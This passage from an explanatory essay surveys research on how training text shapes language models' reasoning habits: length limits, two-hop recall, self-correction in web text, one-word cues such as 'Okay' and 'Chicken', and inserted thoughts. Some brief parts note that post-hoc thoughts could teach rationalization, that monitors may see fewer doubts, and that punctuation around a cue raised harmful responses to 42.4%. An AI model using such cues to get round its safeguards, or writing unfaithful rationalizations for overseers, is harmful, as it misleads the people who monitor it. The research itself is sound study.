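The remaining examples were complete, unlike the cut-off examples in *s1*, so the model still learned to stop, though it learned to stop early.

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only about 3,400 of the 180,000 examples, but it doubled the model's longest output. Average length, the quantity in the simplified calculation above, can therefore be a poor guide to how long a model's outputs will be. A few long examples may be enough for a model to learn that responses can be long. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples with responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words, outputs grew to more than 10,000 words.

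The limit appeared even though the base model had already seen much longer texts in pretraining. Fine-tuning data can evidently outweigh pretraining data in determining how long a finished model's responses are. But Bai and colleagues used the same base model throughout, so their experiment can't show whether different pretraining documents would have raised or lowered the limit.

Similar limits persisted in later models. *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens, with Qwen-Max and LongWriter as the exceptions. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that all the models it tested fell well short of the requested length as that length increased. It also raised one model's average output by 148% without further training, by changing only how the model selected its words, which suggests that at least some of the shortfall was not due to a lack of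 ability.

These limits apply to essays, reports and stories. Reasoning models can write far more when they reason, as the long QwQ traces in Olmo 3's training data show. A model seems to learn separately how long each kind of text should be, as one would expect if it uses the content to determine when to stop. A model that writes short essays may therefore still write long reasoning.

Long documents in pretraining may also have benefits unrelated to when a model stops. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested pretraining on long synthetic documents, or "megadocs". The megadocs improved next-token prediction on both the shorter half of a test set (median 304 tokens) and the longer half (median 1,230 tokens). This improvement may or may not carry over to reasoning.

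### Facts that never share a document

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that writing out steps improves a model's answers, even though it adds no new information about the world, because training text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital but typically doesn't mention its climate, which the page on Paris describes. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then draw on what it learned from the page on Paris.

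In the formal version, the world is a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it, and the learner sees only neighboring pairs. With three variables, it sees A with B and B with C, but never A with C. It can still work out how A affects C by going through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

Suppose A is whether it is winter, B is whether a river is frozen, and C is whether the ferry stays in port. The river is frozen on 90% of winter days. The ferry stays in port on 80% of days when the river is frozen and on 10% of other days. On a winter day, the chance that the ferry stays in port is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73.

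Prystawski and colleagues prove that for an idealized learner, estimating through the intermediate variables is less biased than estimating directly. The learner minimizes its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls every estimate toward even odds. It has no data on winter and ferries together, so the penalty alone sets its direct estimate, at 0.5. Its estimates for neighboring pairs fall between even odds and the truth. If they are 90% of the way from even odds to the truth, the estimate through the river is 0.68, much closer to the true value of 0.73.

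The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data about networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. Each training text listed the values of a few neighboring variables. Some strongly related pairs never appeared in the same text, and the researchers tested the models on estimating how one variable in such a pair affected the other.

Models trained on these local texts did much better when they first generated values for other variables than when they answered directly. In one comparison, models trained on texts that listed nearly all the variables gained little from the extra steps. In another, the texts grouped largely unrelated variables, and the models did not reliably learn connections that they could chain together. For pairs that had appeared together in local texts, direct answers were already almost perfect, so the extra steps were unnecessary.

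Training on local texts also made the reasoning shorter, possibly because of the same stopping effect. Every training text named its target at the start and ended with it, and the models likewise reasoned by listing variables until they reached the one in question. A model trained on texts that listed nearly 100 variables would therefore list many of them before it answered. The shorter reasoning still included enough variables to account for the whole connection 70% of the time, against 69% for models trained on the nearly complete texts.

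The result concerns which facts appear in the same text. Document length is only a rough proxy for this, because a long document can stay on one narrow subject and a short one can connect two distant facts. Cutting documents into training sequences can also separate facts. Ding and colleagues give the example of a text about a conference in Vienna that is cut so that the conference's name is in one sequence and its location is in the next.

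### Two-hop questions without written steps

Two-hop questions can test the same idea in larger models. To answer one, a model must find one fact and use it to look up another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. One document might include the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and another the fact that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was where Russ's spouse was born.

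The researchers made 693 such sets of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, with answers both with and without a CoT, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. On these, the models recalled each fact and usually answered the two-hop question correctly with a CoT, but did no better than chance without one.

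Llama answered some of the questions without a CoT when both facts were in the same training document. It also did so without special training when both facts were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model link Russ directly to Showing. If so, part of the same-document success may be recall rather than reasoning, since a model with that link can answer without using Hay as an intermediate step.

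They also suggest that separate documents cause trouble because the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from one document and to use it as an input from the other. Its internal representation of a name it is about to write may therefore not work as a cue for looking up another fact. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model then reads it as input. A simpler explanation, that the model stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, fits the evidence less well. The facts should be in that wrong order only about half the time, and forcing them into the right order did not help.

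*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) offers some support for the input-output explanation. Zhang and Chen trained transformers on an artificial collection of facts, and a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the connecting name had not appeared in any two-hop training example. They then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the connecting name to the second run as an input token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they trained such a model to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, its accuracy rose and then declined.

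Models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents without a CoT. In another experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama learned an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and had to combine it with a real one, such as who created that language. It got about 20% of these questions right without a CoT. Since it knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, its success rate when it knew both facts was probably closer to 30%. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it. The result suggests that the complete failure with two invented facts reflects the effects of fine-tuning as much as a general limit of language models.

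Newer models do much better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (radon). Without a CoT, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while the older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. With real facts, it is hard to rule out that a model saw the beginning and end of the chain in the same document. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions for which that might have happened. Such a shortcut seems unlikely for Tesla and radon.

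Putting the facts together does not always help a model that has had only pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them prompts with three people's birth years and three statements of the form "X was born in the same year as Y". The models had to give the birth year of one of the Xs, and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The need to write out steps therefore depends on a model's size and training as well as on which facts share a document, and it seems to be shrinking in the strongest models.

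### More need, less habit

A model trained on short documents might thus need to reason in writing more than other models but do it less. Short documents leave more related facts in separate texts, so the model has to write out more connecting steps to answer correctly. But they also end sooner, which leaves less room for such steps, so the model trains on fewer examples of them.

The models that Prystawski and colleagues trained produced useful intermediate steps without prompting, but their training texts were already lists of connected variables, in exactly the format the reasoning required. A short social media post seldom connects one fact to the next in this way.

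Researchers could pretrain models on the same facts while separately varying document length and whether related facts appear in the same document. This would test how document length affects both a model's need to write out its reasoning and its habit of doing so. No known study has done this with a large model.

Habit is probably the easier of the two to change after pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to get a model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. They suspect this worked because the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining. If so, a model pretrained only on short posts might not respond as well.

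Longer documents would not simply reverse these effects. A text that connects Russ to Showing through Hay gives the model an example of a written step, but it also makes that step less necessary by putting Russ and Showing in the same document. A text of the same length that mentions Russ and Showing without explaining the connection would also make the step less necessary, without encouraging the model to write it out. Document length may therefore matter less for written reasoning than whether the author wrote out the steps.

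## Text that shows working and text that shows only results

Most authors leave out the steps of their reasoning. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the "compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process". A research paper, for example, states its claims but omits much of the thinking that led to them, which Ruan and colleagues call latent thoughts. An expert reader can often reconstruct these thoughts, but pretraining gives a model only the published words.

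To fill in some of what was missing, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a passage and its continuation and had it write the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from one to the other. For example, one web page said that a statistical method requires centering the data, and GPT-4o-mini added an explanation of why. After further training on text with such additions, a small model scored 25.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of the original text. But GPT-4o-mini was given each conclusion before it wrote the reasoning. The reasoning is a plausible way to reach that conclusion, though the author may have reached it differently.

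### One problem in four genres

One of the test problems in that study says that two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35 and asks for the greater one. Different genres might treat it like this:

- **Answer key:** "324."
- **Textbook derivation:** "Let the squares be n² and (n + 1)². Their difference is 2n + 1 = 35, so n = 17, and the greater square is 18² = 324."
- **Forum thread:** One user finds that n = 17 and posts 289 as the answer. Another points out that 289 is the smaller square. Someone else offers a shortcut: consecutive squares differ by the sum of their roots, and 35 = 17 + 18.
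- **Reasoning trace:** "Okay, the difference is 2n + 1, so n = 17, and 17² = 289. Wait, they want the greater one. That's 18² = 324. Let me check: 324 − 289 = 35. Good."

When a model trains on the answer key, the loss after the problem depends only on how well it predicts "324", so it has to do any calculation internally. When it trains on the derivation, the loss also depends on how well it predicts each step, which trains it to write the steps out. The forum thread adds a mistake and a correction written by different people, while in the trace one writer makes the mistake and corrects it.

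A textbook derivation is also a finished product. Its author may have found the answer by trying squares one after another and only then written the algebra. The steps justify the answer without recording how the author found it. A model that learned to reason only from such text might likewise write a good justification for an answer it had reached in some other way, so text that shows working does not necessarily teach faithful reasoning.

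### Documents that demonstrate a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to trace models' reasoning back to particular pretraining documents. Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results. This would take far too much computation, so the researchers estimated the influence mathematically. Roughly, they compared the change a document makes to the model's weights with the change that would make a given response more likely. The closer the match, the higher the document's score. A score of 1 means the document raised the logarithm of the response's probability by 1, making the response about 2.7 times as likely.

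The researchers scored 5 million 512-token documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents ranked below the top 500, so the low figures do not simply reflect answers missing from the sample.

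The influential documents for mathematics often demonstrated a method. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 with the smaller one. A document that made one slope calculation more likely also tended to make others with different numbers more likely. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the top documents about ten times as often as its share of the data would predict. Code and StackExchange were also overrepresented among the documents that made the responses less likely.

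One influential document was a JavaScript function that calculates a slope. Another was a multiple-choice question whose "solution" gave only the letter of the correct option, but that option was the formula for the slope. An answer key can teach a method if the answer is itself a method. Genre is thus only a rough guide to what a document teaches, as length is to which facts it connects.

Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that rarer documents outside it might matter more. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning. The prompt is a bigger limitation for studying whether models write out reasoning by habit, because their example of an arithmetic question tells the model to think step by step. The experiment helps explain where a model learned the steps it writes, but not why it would write them without being told to.

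### Where self-correction appears in web text

Two groups looked for the origins of that habit in mathematical web pages. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that solutions from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already contained words associated with self-checking, such as "recheck", before any reinforcement learning. They suspected that the model had picked up the behavior in pretraining.

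Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o list phrases typical of a solver who suddenly notices a mistake or a better approach. They then searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used for pretraining. Many of the matches came from forum threads in which several users proposed approaches, abandoned some and corrected errors. They suggest that long chains of thought may have originated in human dialogue. They add that forums are common in OpenWebMath, so a search would turn up many forum threads even if self-correction were no more frequent there than elsewhere. Comparing the rate of self-correction across genres would show whether it is more frequent in forums.

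Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, counted four behaviors:

- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into intermediate steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result.

They sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model count how often each behavior occurred in each document. Backtracking and verification were rare, even though both collections consist of text chosen for mathematics. This is compatible with the many matches that Yeo and colleagues found, because a behavior that is rare in the average document can still occur many times in a large collection.

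### Training on text with more or less checking

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether these behaviors affect what a model learns later. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviors more often from the start.

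To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, the researchers made two training sets from OpenWebMath, one from documents that contained the behaviors and one from documents that contained little of them. The larger Qwen model rewrote every document as a question, a thought process and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about seven times as many as the social media posts had in the experiment by Xing and colleagues.

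Llama then went through continued pretraining on one of the sets, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model trained on the set with a lot of checking and backtracking did about as well as Qwen. The model trained on the other set improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

Both sets contained written-out thoughts, so the experiment compared working that includes checks and changes of direction with working that mostly goes straight to the answer, rather than working with bare results. The difference may not come from natural web text alone, because the researchers told the rewriting model to include the behaviors in one set and gave no such instruction for the other. The sets also came from different documents, which may have covered different mathematics.

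An earlier experiment in the same study came closer to testing text without reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 Countdown examples. When the chains of thought in these examples were empty or filled with placeholder tokens, Llama ended up solving only 30% to 35% of the puzzles, about the same as with no fine-tuning. Empty chains also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it had started with. That resembles the loss of reasoning that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* found after fine-tuning on answers alone.

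Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they contained the behaviors. Llama therefore seems to have learned a way of working from these examples rather than a set of solutions. A developer who filters training text by checking only the final answers could miss what matters most for the model's habits.

In a Llama model fine-tuned on all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. It still wrote out its search, but a reader could no longer see why it had rejected an attempt.

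Yeo and colleagues suggest that training on results-focused text before reinforcement learning might have done similar damage. They failed to get long chains of thought from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning alone, and they offer two possible explanations, which they did not test. The model's developers may have trained it on too many short, test-like problems and solutions, or it may have been too small.

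### One word that brings out reasoning

Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions are public, so other researchers can change the text and repeat part of the training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* to study how the first words of a response affect the rest. Their experiments are the most direct evidence so far that a base model learns several genres and that small signals determine which one it continues.

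Researchers supplied the beginning of a response and let the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model write the rest. The most useful opening was a period to end the prompt's last sentence, a blank line and the word "Okay". With this opening, the share of correct responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without it.

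The cue contains no hint about mathematics and no instruction to reason. The researchers found it without using correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems for every opening, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. In a broader test of 500 openings, the best scored only about one point higher.

In one problem, two-thirds of a school's students, 834 in all, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. When the response began with "Answer", the model gave the wrong answer, 1,002, and stopped after five tokens. When it began with "Okay", the model worked through the fraction in 335 tokens and got the right answer, 1,251.

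Without intervention, the model switched between these ways of responding, even though the prompt told it to solve the problem step by step. About 29% of its responses began with a blank line, and nearly all of those continued with "Okay". Another 56% began on the next line without a blank one, and the most common first word was "Answer". Multiplying the shares shows that about one response in six began on the next line with "Answer", and only 14% of those were correct. Some of the model's apparent inability to reason therefore came from continuing its response as a different kind of text.

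The cue also made responses longer. The median length doubled, from 740 tokens to 1,488. The mean rose from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but it is a poor guide to a typical response because the longest responses raise it so much. About 12% of responses without the cue reached the limit of 31,744 tokens, and these account for roughly four-fifths of the 4,800-token mean. With the cue, 16% reached the limit.

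Greater length does not explain the higher accuracy. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as those with "Okay" but less accurate than those with no cue. When the researchers cut off all responses at the same number of tokens, the cue still improved accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Adding a random word after the blank line also made responses longer, but accuracy was only 33% to 47%.

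### Turning "Chicken" into a reasoning cue

In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". This could explain why the word works as a cue, but so could the way people ordinarily use it. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by editing the data and repeating the midtraining.

All three runs started from the same pretrained model and used 10 billion tokens of midtraining text in the same order. The first used the original text. The second used the text with "okay" replaced by "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that replacement and also used "Okay," instead of the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer documents. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 responses that were correct.

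| Beginning of the response | Original text | "Okay" replaced with "Chicken" | "Okay" also used to introduce questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

A model trained on the original text tended to write about chickens when it had to begin with "Chicken". When asked to factor an algebraic expression, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. A model trained on the text with the replacement wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird in ordinary sentences, so the new meaning depended on where the word appeared.

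The last run linked "Okay" to another genre. When a response to the same factoring problem began with "Okay", the model asked an unrelated question about a linear equation, answered it in one line and stopped after 35 tokens. It still solved the original problem when the response began with "Chicken", so the edit had removed only the connection between "Okay" and the model's ability to reason.

The scores in the table are lower than 78% partly because these runs used a tenth of the usual midtraining text. When the researchers made the "Chicken" replacement in all 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the unedited text. With "Okay", both models scored about 75%.

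Surprisingly, "Okay" still worked after the researchers had removed it from midtraining. They suggest that the model had already learned the association in pretraining, since the cue raised accuracy even before midtraining. The model kept this ability but would almost never write "Okay" after a blank line on its own, as the word's probability there fell from 0.15 to about one in two million.

The same method could help answer the question that Xing and colleagues left open. If the right opening restored the accuracy of a model trained on short posts, the posts would have mainly changed how the model tends to respond. If the model wrote out its reasoning again but its accuracy did not recover, the posts would have damaged its ability to reason.

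As a side effect of the editing, accuracy without any cue rose from 13.8% to 23.3% after the replacement, and it rose in the full-length run too. The edited models more often began with "To", as in "To solve this", which may have helped, but the researchers don't claim to have found the cause. Each condition in the table comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance. The effects on "Okay" and "Chicken" are much too large to be likely due to chance, and similar edits produced them again.

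One of those edits involved "Alright", which opens 6% of the traces. The researchers replaced it with "Duck" and then used "Alright," to introduce the one-letter answers in flashcards made from Reddit threads. These flashcards are among the shortest texts in the data and make up about 6% of its tokens. Accuracy with "Alright" fell to 6.5%, below the 25.9% without a cue, while accuracy with "Duck", "Okay" and "Hmm" stayed above 33%.

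In both experiments, the researchers removed the word from the traces before they attached it to short answers. The results therefore don't show what happens when the same opening leads to full reasoning in some documents and bare answers in others, a situation closer to ordinary training data.

Creating an association took few edits. In SmolLM3-3B, another open model, reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the final training stage. Wang and colleagues changed "Okay" to "Chicken" at about 1,500 places in a collection of 1.7 million documents. Accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%, compared with 19.0% for "Okay". When they increased the share of traces to 10%, accuracy was about 26% with either word.

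However, a word can raise accuracy even if it opens few traces. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the 148,607 traces in Olmo 3's data, but on the original text it raised accuracy to 30.4%, nearly as high as "Okay" did. Perhaps the model had learned from elsewhere in the text that "Hmm" belongs to the same style.

The researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the midtraining text, then prompted with either "Think duck duck goose" or "Think step by step". Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 16.5% with "Think duck duck goose". It also rose with "Think step by step", from 12.2% to 14.9%, even though "step by step" was no longer in the midtraining text. An instruction to reason may work partly because of the text that surrounded it in training, whatever its words mean.

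### Which texts the responses resemble

The edits show that a word's effect can come from training text. To see which genre the model's responses resemble after each opening, Wang and colleagues compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network, between responses and training documents. They recorded about 48,500 states from 12,738 training documents in eight groups, such as reasoning traces, expository mathematics, code, and short questions and answers. For points throughout each response, they found the ten most similar training states and counted how many came from each group.

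Compared with responses that had no cue, those that began with "Answer" were closer to short question-and-answer text, those that began with "To" were closer to expository mathematics, and those that began with "Okay" were closer to reasoning traces. The responses also differed in length and style, as this table shows. Its scores come from four responses per problem, so they differ slightly from those above.

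| Beginning of the response | Correct | Median length in tokens | Contains a checking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 41.5% | 740 | 49% |
| "Answer" | 17.2% | 5 | 1% |
| "To" | 56.7% | 368 | 5% |
| "Okay" | 76.9% | 1,488 | 97% |
| "Problem" | 6.3% | 722 | 16% |

The same model wrote a median of 5 tokens or nearly 1,500, depending on one or two words. This difference is larger than any effect of document length in the previous section. A model can learn from millions of answers without working and still reason at length when its response starts like a reasoning trace.

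The cue "To" helps separate length from completeness. It led to textbook-style derivations, with phrases such as "First, we need to find". These were a quarter as long as the "Okay" responses and almost never included a check, but they were right more often than responses without a cue. A monitor would have less to read and might still see every step of the solution, but it would see few of the doubts and changes of mind that the "Okay" responses contained.

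Counting checking phrases measures only wording. The researchers searched for expressions such as "let me check" and "verify", which longer responses are more likely to contain. A model that has learned to write like a reasoning trace may produce "Wait, let me double-check" because such text usually contains it, whether or not the check affects the answer. No known study has tested whether it does by running a hint test on these responses or cutting them short.

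Comparing hidden states is informative but imprecise. When the researchers used the same method to identify which of eight groups a training document's state came from, it was right 67% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Similarity also doesn't show which documents caused a response. The edits are much stronger evidence of that, but only for the words the researchers edited.

A response can also resemble reasoning text without containing any reasoning. "Problem" moved responses toward a group of training texts about how to reason, such as descriptions of plans and strategies. In one example, the model had to find t(g(16)), where t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x. It restated the problem, wrote a "Fine-grained rationale" and listed the steps: compute g(16), substitute the result and simplify. It never carried them out, so it skipped steps in the sense used for the social media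 experiment. Training on text that describes reasoning but contains none could teach a model to write the same way.

Punctuation around a cue can also matter. The researchers gave the model harmful requests and had it begin either with the usual blank line and "Okay" or with "Okay," on the same line as the prompt. Both versions moved the hidden states toward reasoning traces. After the blank line, the model tended to consider the request before it responded, and 0.2% of its responses were harmful. With "Okay," on the same line, it often began giving instructions immediately, and 42.4% of its responses were harmful.

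### Models and prompts for which the cues fail

The effect of a cue varies between models. With the best cue for each, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72% to 87% for Qwen3-14B ("Alright,") and from 19% to 51% for SmolLM3-3B (a blank line and "The"). But Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt used for Olmo 3, 94% of Llama's responses contained no answer that the grading program could identify, and no cue raised its score above 2%. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7% without a cue, and every cue they tried lowered that score ("Okay" lowered it to 15.3%).

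They suggest the difference may lie in the training data. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 had both seen many synthetic traces that began with the same few words, so cues may be unusually powerful in these models. A model that had learned from more varied human writing might still reason, but lack a single word that reliably triggers it. Alternatively, Llama-3.1-8B may have lacked the ability that a cue would bring out, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote out solutions without a cue and scored 63.3%, and "Okay" lowered its score to 60.0%.

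The timing of a cue matters too. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo 3's responses, about 70% were correct, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to 30% or less. By then the model had written enough text of another kind that one word could change how it wrote only briefly.

After full post-training, the cue had little effect. It raised the score of Olmo 3's Instruct version from 92.1% to 93.7% and left the Think version at about 96%. Base models show the habits they learned from their training text, but their sensitivity to a single word doesn't carry over to post-trained models that already reason reliably.

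These experiments varied the midtraining data, mainly synthetic traces and short questions and answers, but not how much of the much larger pretraining collection shows its working. Since "Okay" already helped before midtraining, some of the association must come from that collection, but nobody has identified the documents responsible. They could be forum threads, as Yeo and colleagues' search would suggest, or text written by other models and posted online. Removing each of these from pretraining in turn and testing the cue again would help to separate their effects.

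## Adding written-out thinking during pretraining and midtraining

Published text often omits its author's reasoning, so some developers add reasoning to the training data. They have a model reconstruct the thoughts behind a document or insert thoughts between its passages, or they mix in long reasoning traces on separate problems. Each approach has raised scores on reasoning tests. Fewer studies have measured how much the trained models write, and in one of those studies the longest responses contained almost no reasoning.

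### One sentence before and after

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* that some tokens are very hard to predict without working something out first. Their example is 890, the answer to a multi-step algebra problem. The table applies each treatment to a sentence ending in that number. The wording is made up, and the added text is in italics.

| Treatment | Training text |
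|---|---|
| None | The largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100 is 890. |
| Thought before the text | *I need a condition on n. Hmm, at n = −10 the expression is −900, so that's the remainder. Then n + 10 has to divide 900, and the largest divisor is 900 itself.* The largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100 is 890. |
| Thought between passages | The largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100 *(the remainder is −900, so n + 10 must divide 900)* is 890. |
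| Thought after the text | The largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100 is 890. *Why 890? The division leaves −900, so n + 10 can be at most 900.* |
| Separate reasoning trace | *What is the largest n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100? Okay, n = 5 gives 225, and 15 divides that. But how large can n get? The remainder is −900, so n + 10 divides 900. Wait, does the sign matter? No. So n = 890.* |

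The position of a thought affects what the model learns from it. The model can use the algebra to predict "890" if the algebra comes first. If it comes afterwards, the model has to predict the first "890" without it, and then learns to explain a number it has already read. Wang, Yang and colleagues put the thought afterwards, and this still works well, perhaps because the thought often derives the result again. But this order could also teach a model to rationalize.

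Except in the separate trace, whoever writes the thought has already seen the conclusion, as GPT-4o-mini had in the experiment by Ruan and colleagues.

### Thoughts behind legal and mathematical texts

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested adding thoughts before the text, a method they call Reasoning CPT (for "continual pretraining"). They used 150,000 short texts from OpenWebMath and 150,000 from US court opinions. One of the mathematical texts gives a two-part lemma whose entire proof is a statement that the result is immediate from the definitions. The added thought consists of recalling those definitions, checking each part, pausing to ask "does this really follow from the definitions?", and deciding to mark the proof as trivial.

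The researchers used thoughts from the chat version of Gemma2-9B to train the base version, so any improvement didn't depend on copying a much stronger model. The control models trained on the same texts without thoughts. This table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects.

| Further training | Science and mathematics | Social sciences | Humanities | All subjects |
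|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 74.5 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Legal texts | 66.2 | 75.9 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Legal texts with thoughts | 68.3 | 77.2 | 59.0 | 68.1 |
| Mathematical texts | 67.0 | 74.5 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| Mathematical texts with thoughts | 69.4 | 77.1 | 60.5 | 69.1 |

The gains carried over to subjects outside the training text. Legal texts with thoughts raised the science and mathematics score by 4.3 points, about half of which came from the legal texts alone. Mathematical texts raised the social science score by 2.6 points with thoughts but didn't raise it without them. Adding thoughts more than doubled the amount of training text, but models trained with them still scored higher than models trained without them at equal numbers of training tokens.

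This is one of the few experiments that also measured reasoning length. On questions that GPT-4o had rated easy, the models trained with thoughts wrote less than the control models and were about as accurate. On the hardest questions, they wrote more and scored about 52%, against 44% for the controls, so the longer reasoning seemed to help there.

Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the training data, where longer texts tended to have longer thoughts. That explanation seems incomplete, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is equally short whether the question is easy or hard. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the models write out their thoughts by habit, because every test prompt included two examples with written thoughts that even the control models could follow.

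### Thoughts between passages

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that developers usually teach reasoning too late, after pretraining has largely determined what a model can do. One of their remedies, which Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training* presents separately, has three steps:

1. A model inserts thoughts at suitable points in ordinary pretraining text.
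2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trains on half of this text, learning to predict both the original words and the thoughts.
3. For the other half, the model reads the beginning of a passage, writes a thought and then continues the passage. Another model compares the continuation with the real one and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough and 0 if they don't.

The last step is reinforcement learning, but it needs no questions with known answers because the rest of the document serves as the answer.

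The researchers then gave the model standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy on five benchmarks. The average was 12.0% without any midtraining and 38.4% with the full procedure, which was more than twice the score after midtraining on the original text. Most of this improvement came from the inserted thoughts, since a model that trained on 7.8 billion tokens of text with thoughts but skipped the third step reached 33.5%.

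During the third step, the thoughts grew longer as the rewards rose, but this correlation doesn't show why. The model may have needed the extra tokens to make better predictions, or reinforcement learning may have lengthened its thoughts for some other reason. It is also less clear than for Reasoning CPT whether the gains carry over to other domains. Four of the five benchmarks are in mathematics and the fifth is in science, and the later training used mathematics problems, so the average could have risen without any improvement outside mathematics.

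Both of these experiments started from a pretrained model. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and one on documents followed by thoughts. The model without thoughts was trained on about three times as many documents, since thoughts took up much of the other model's text. It nevertheless scored 19.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while the model trained with thoughts scored 50.1%.

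The gap was even larger after both models were fine-tuned on the same reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model pretrained with thoughts then scored 82.4% on MATH-500, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary one. However, the pretraining thoughts were written by a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The model pretrained with thoughts had therefore been trained on this style of reasoning for most of its training, whereas the ordinary one was trained on it only at the end. Technical documents also received longer thoughts, so adding thoughts shifted the training mix toward technical subjects.

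### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

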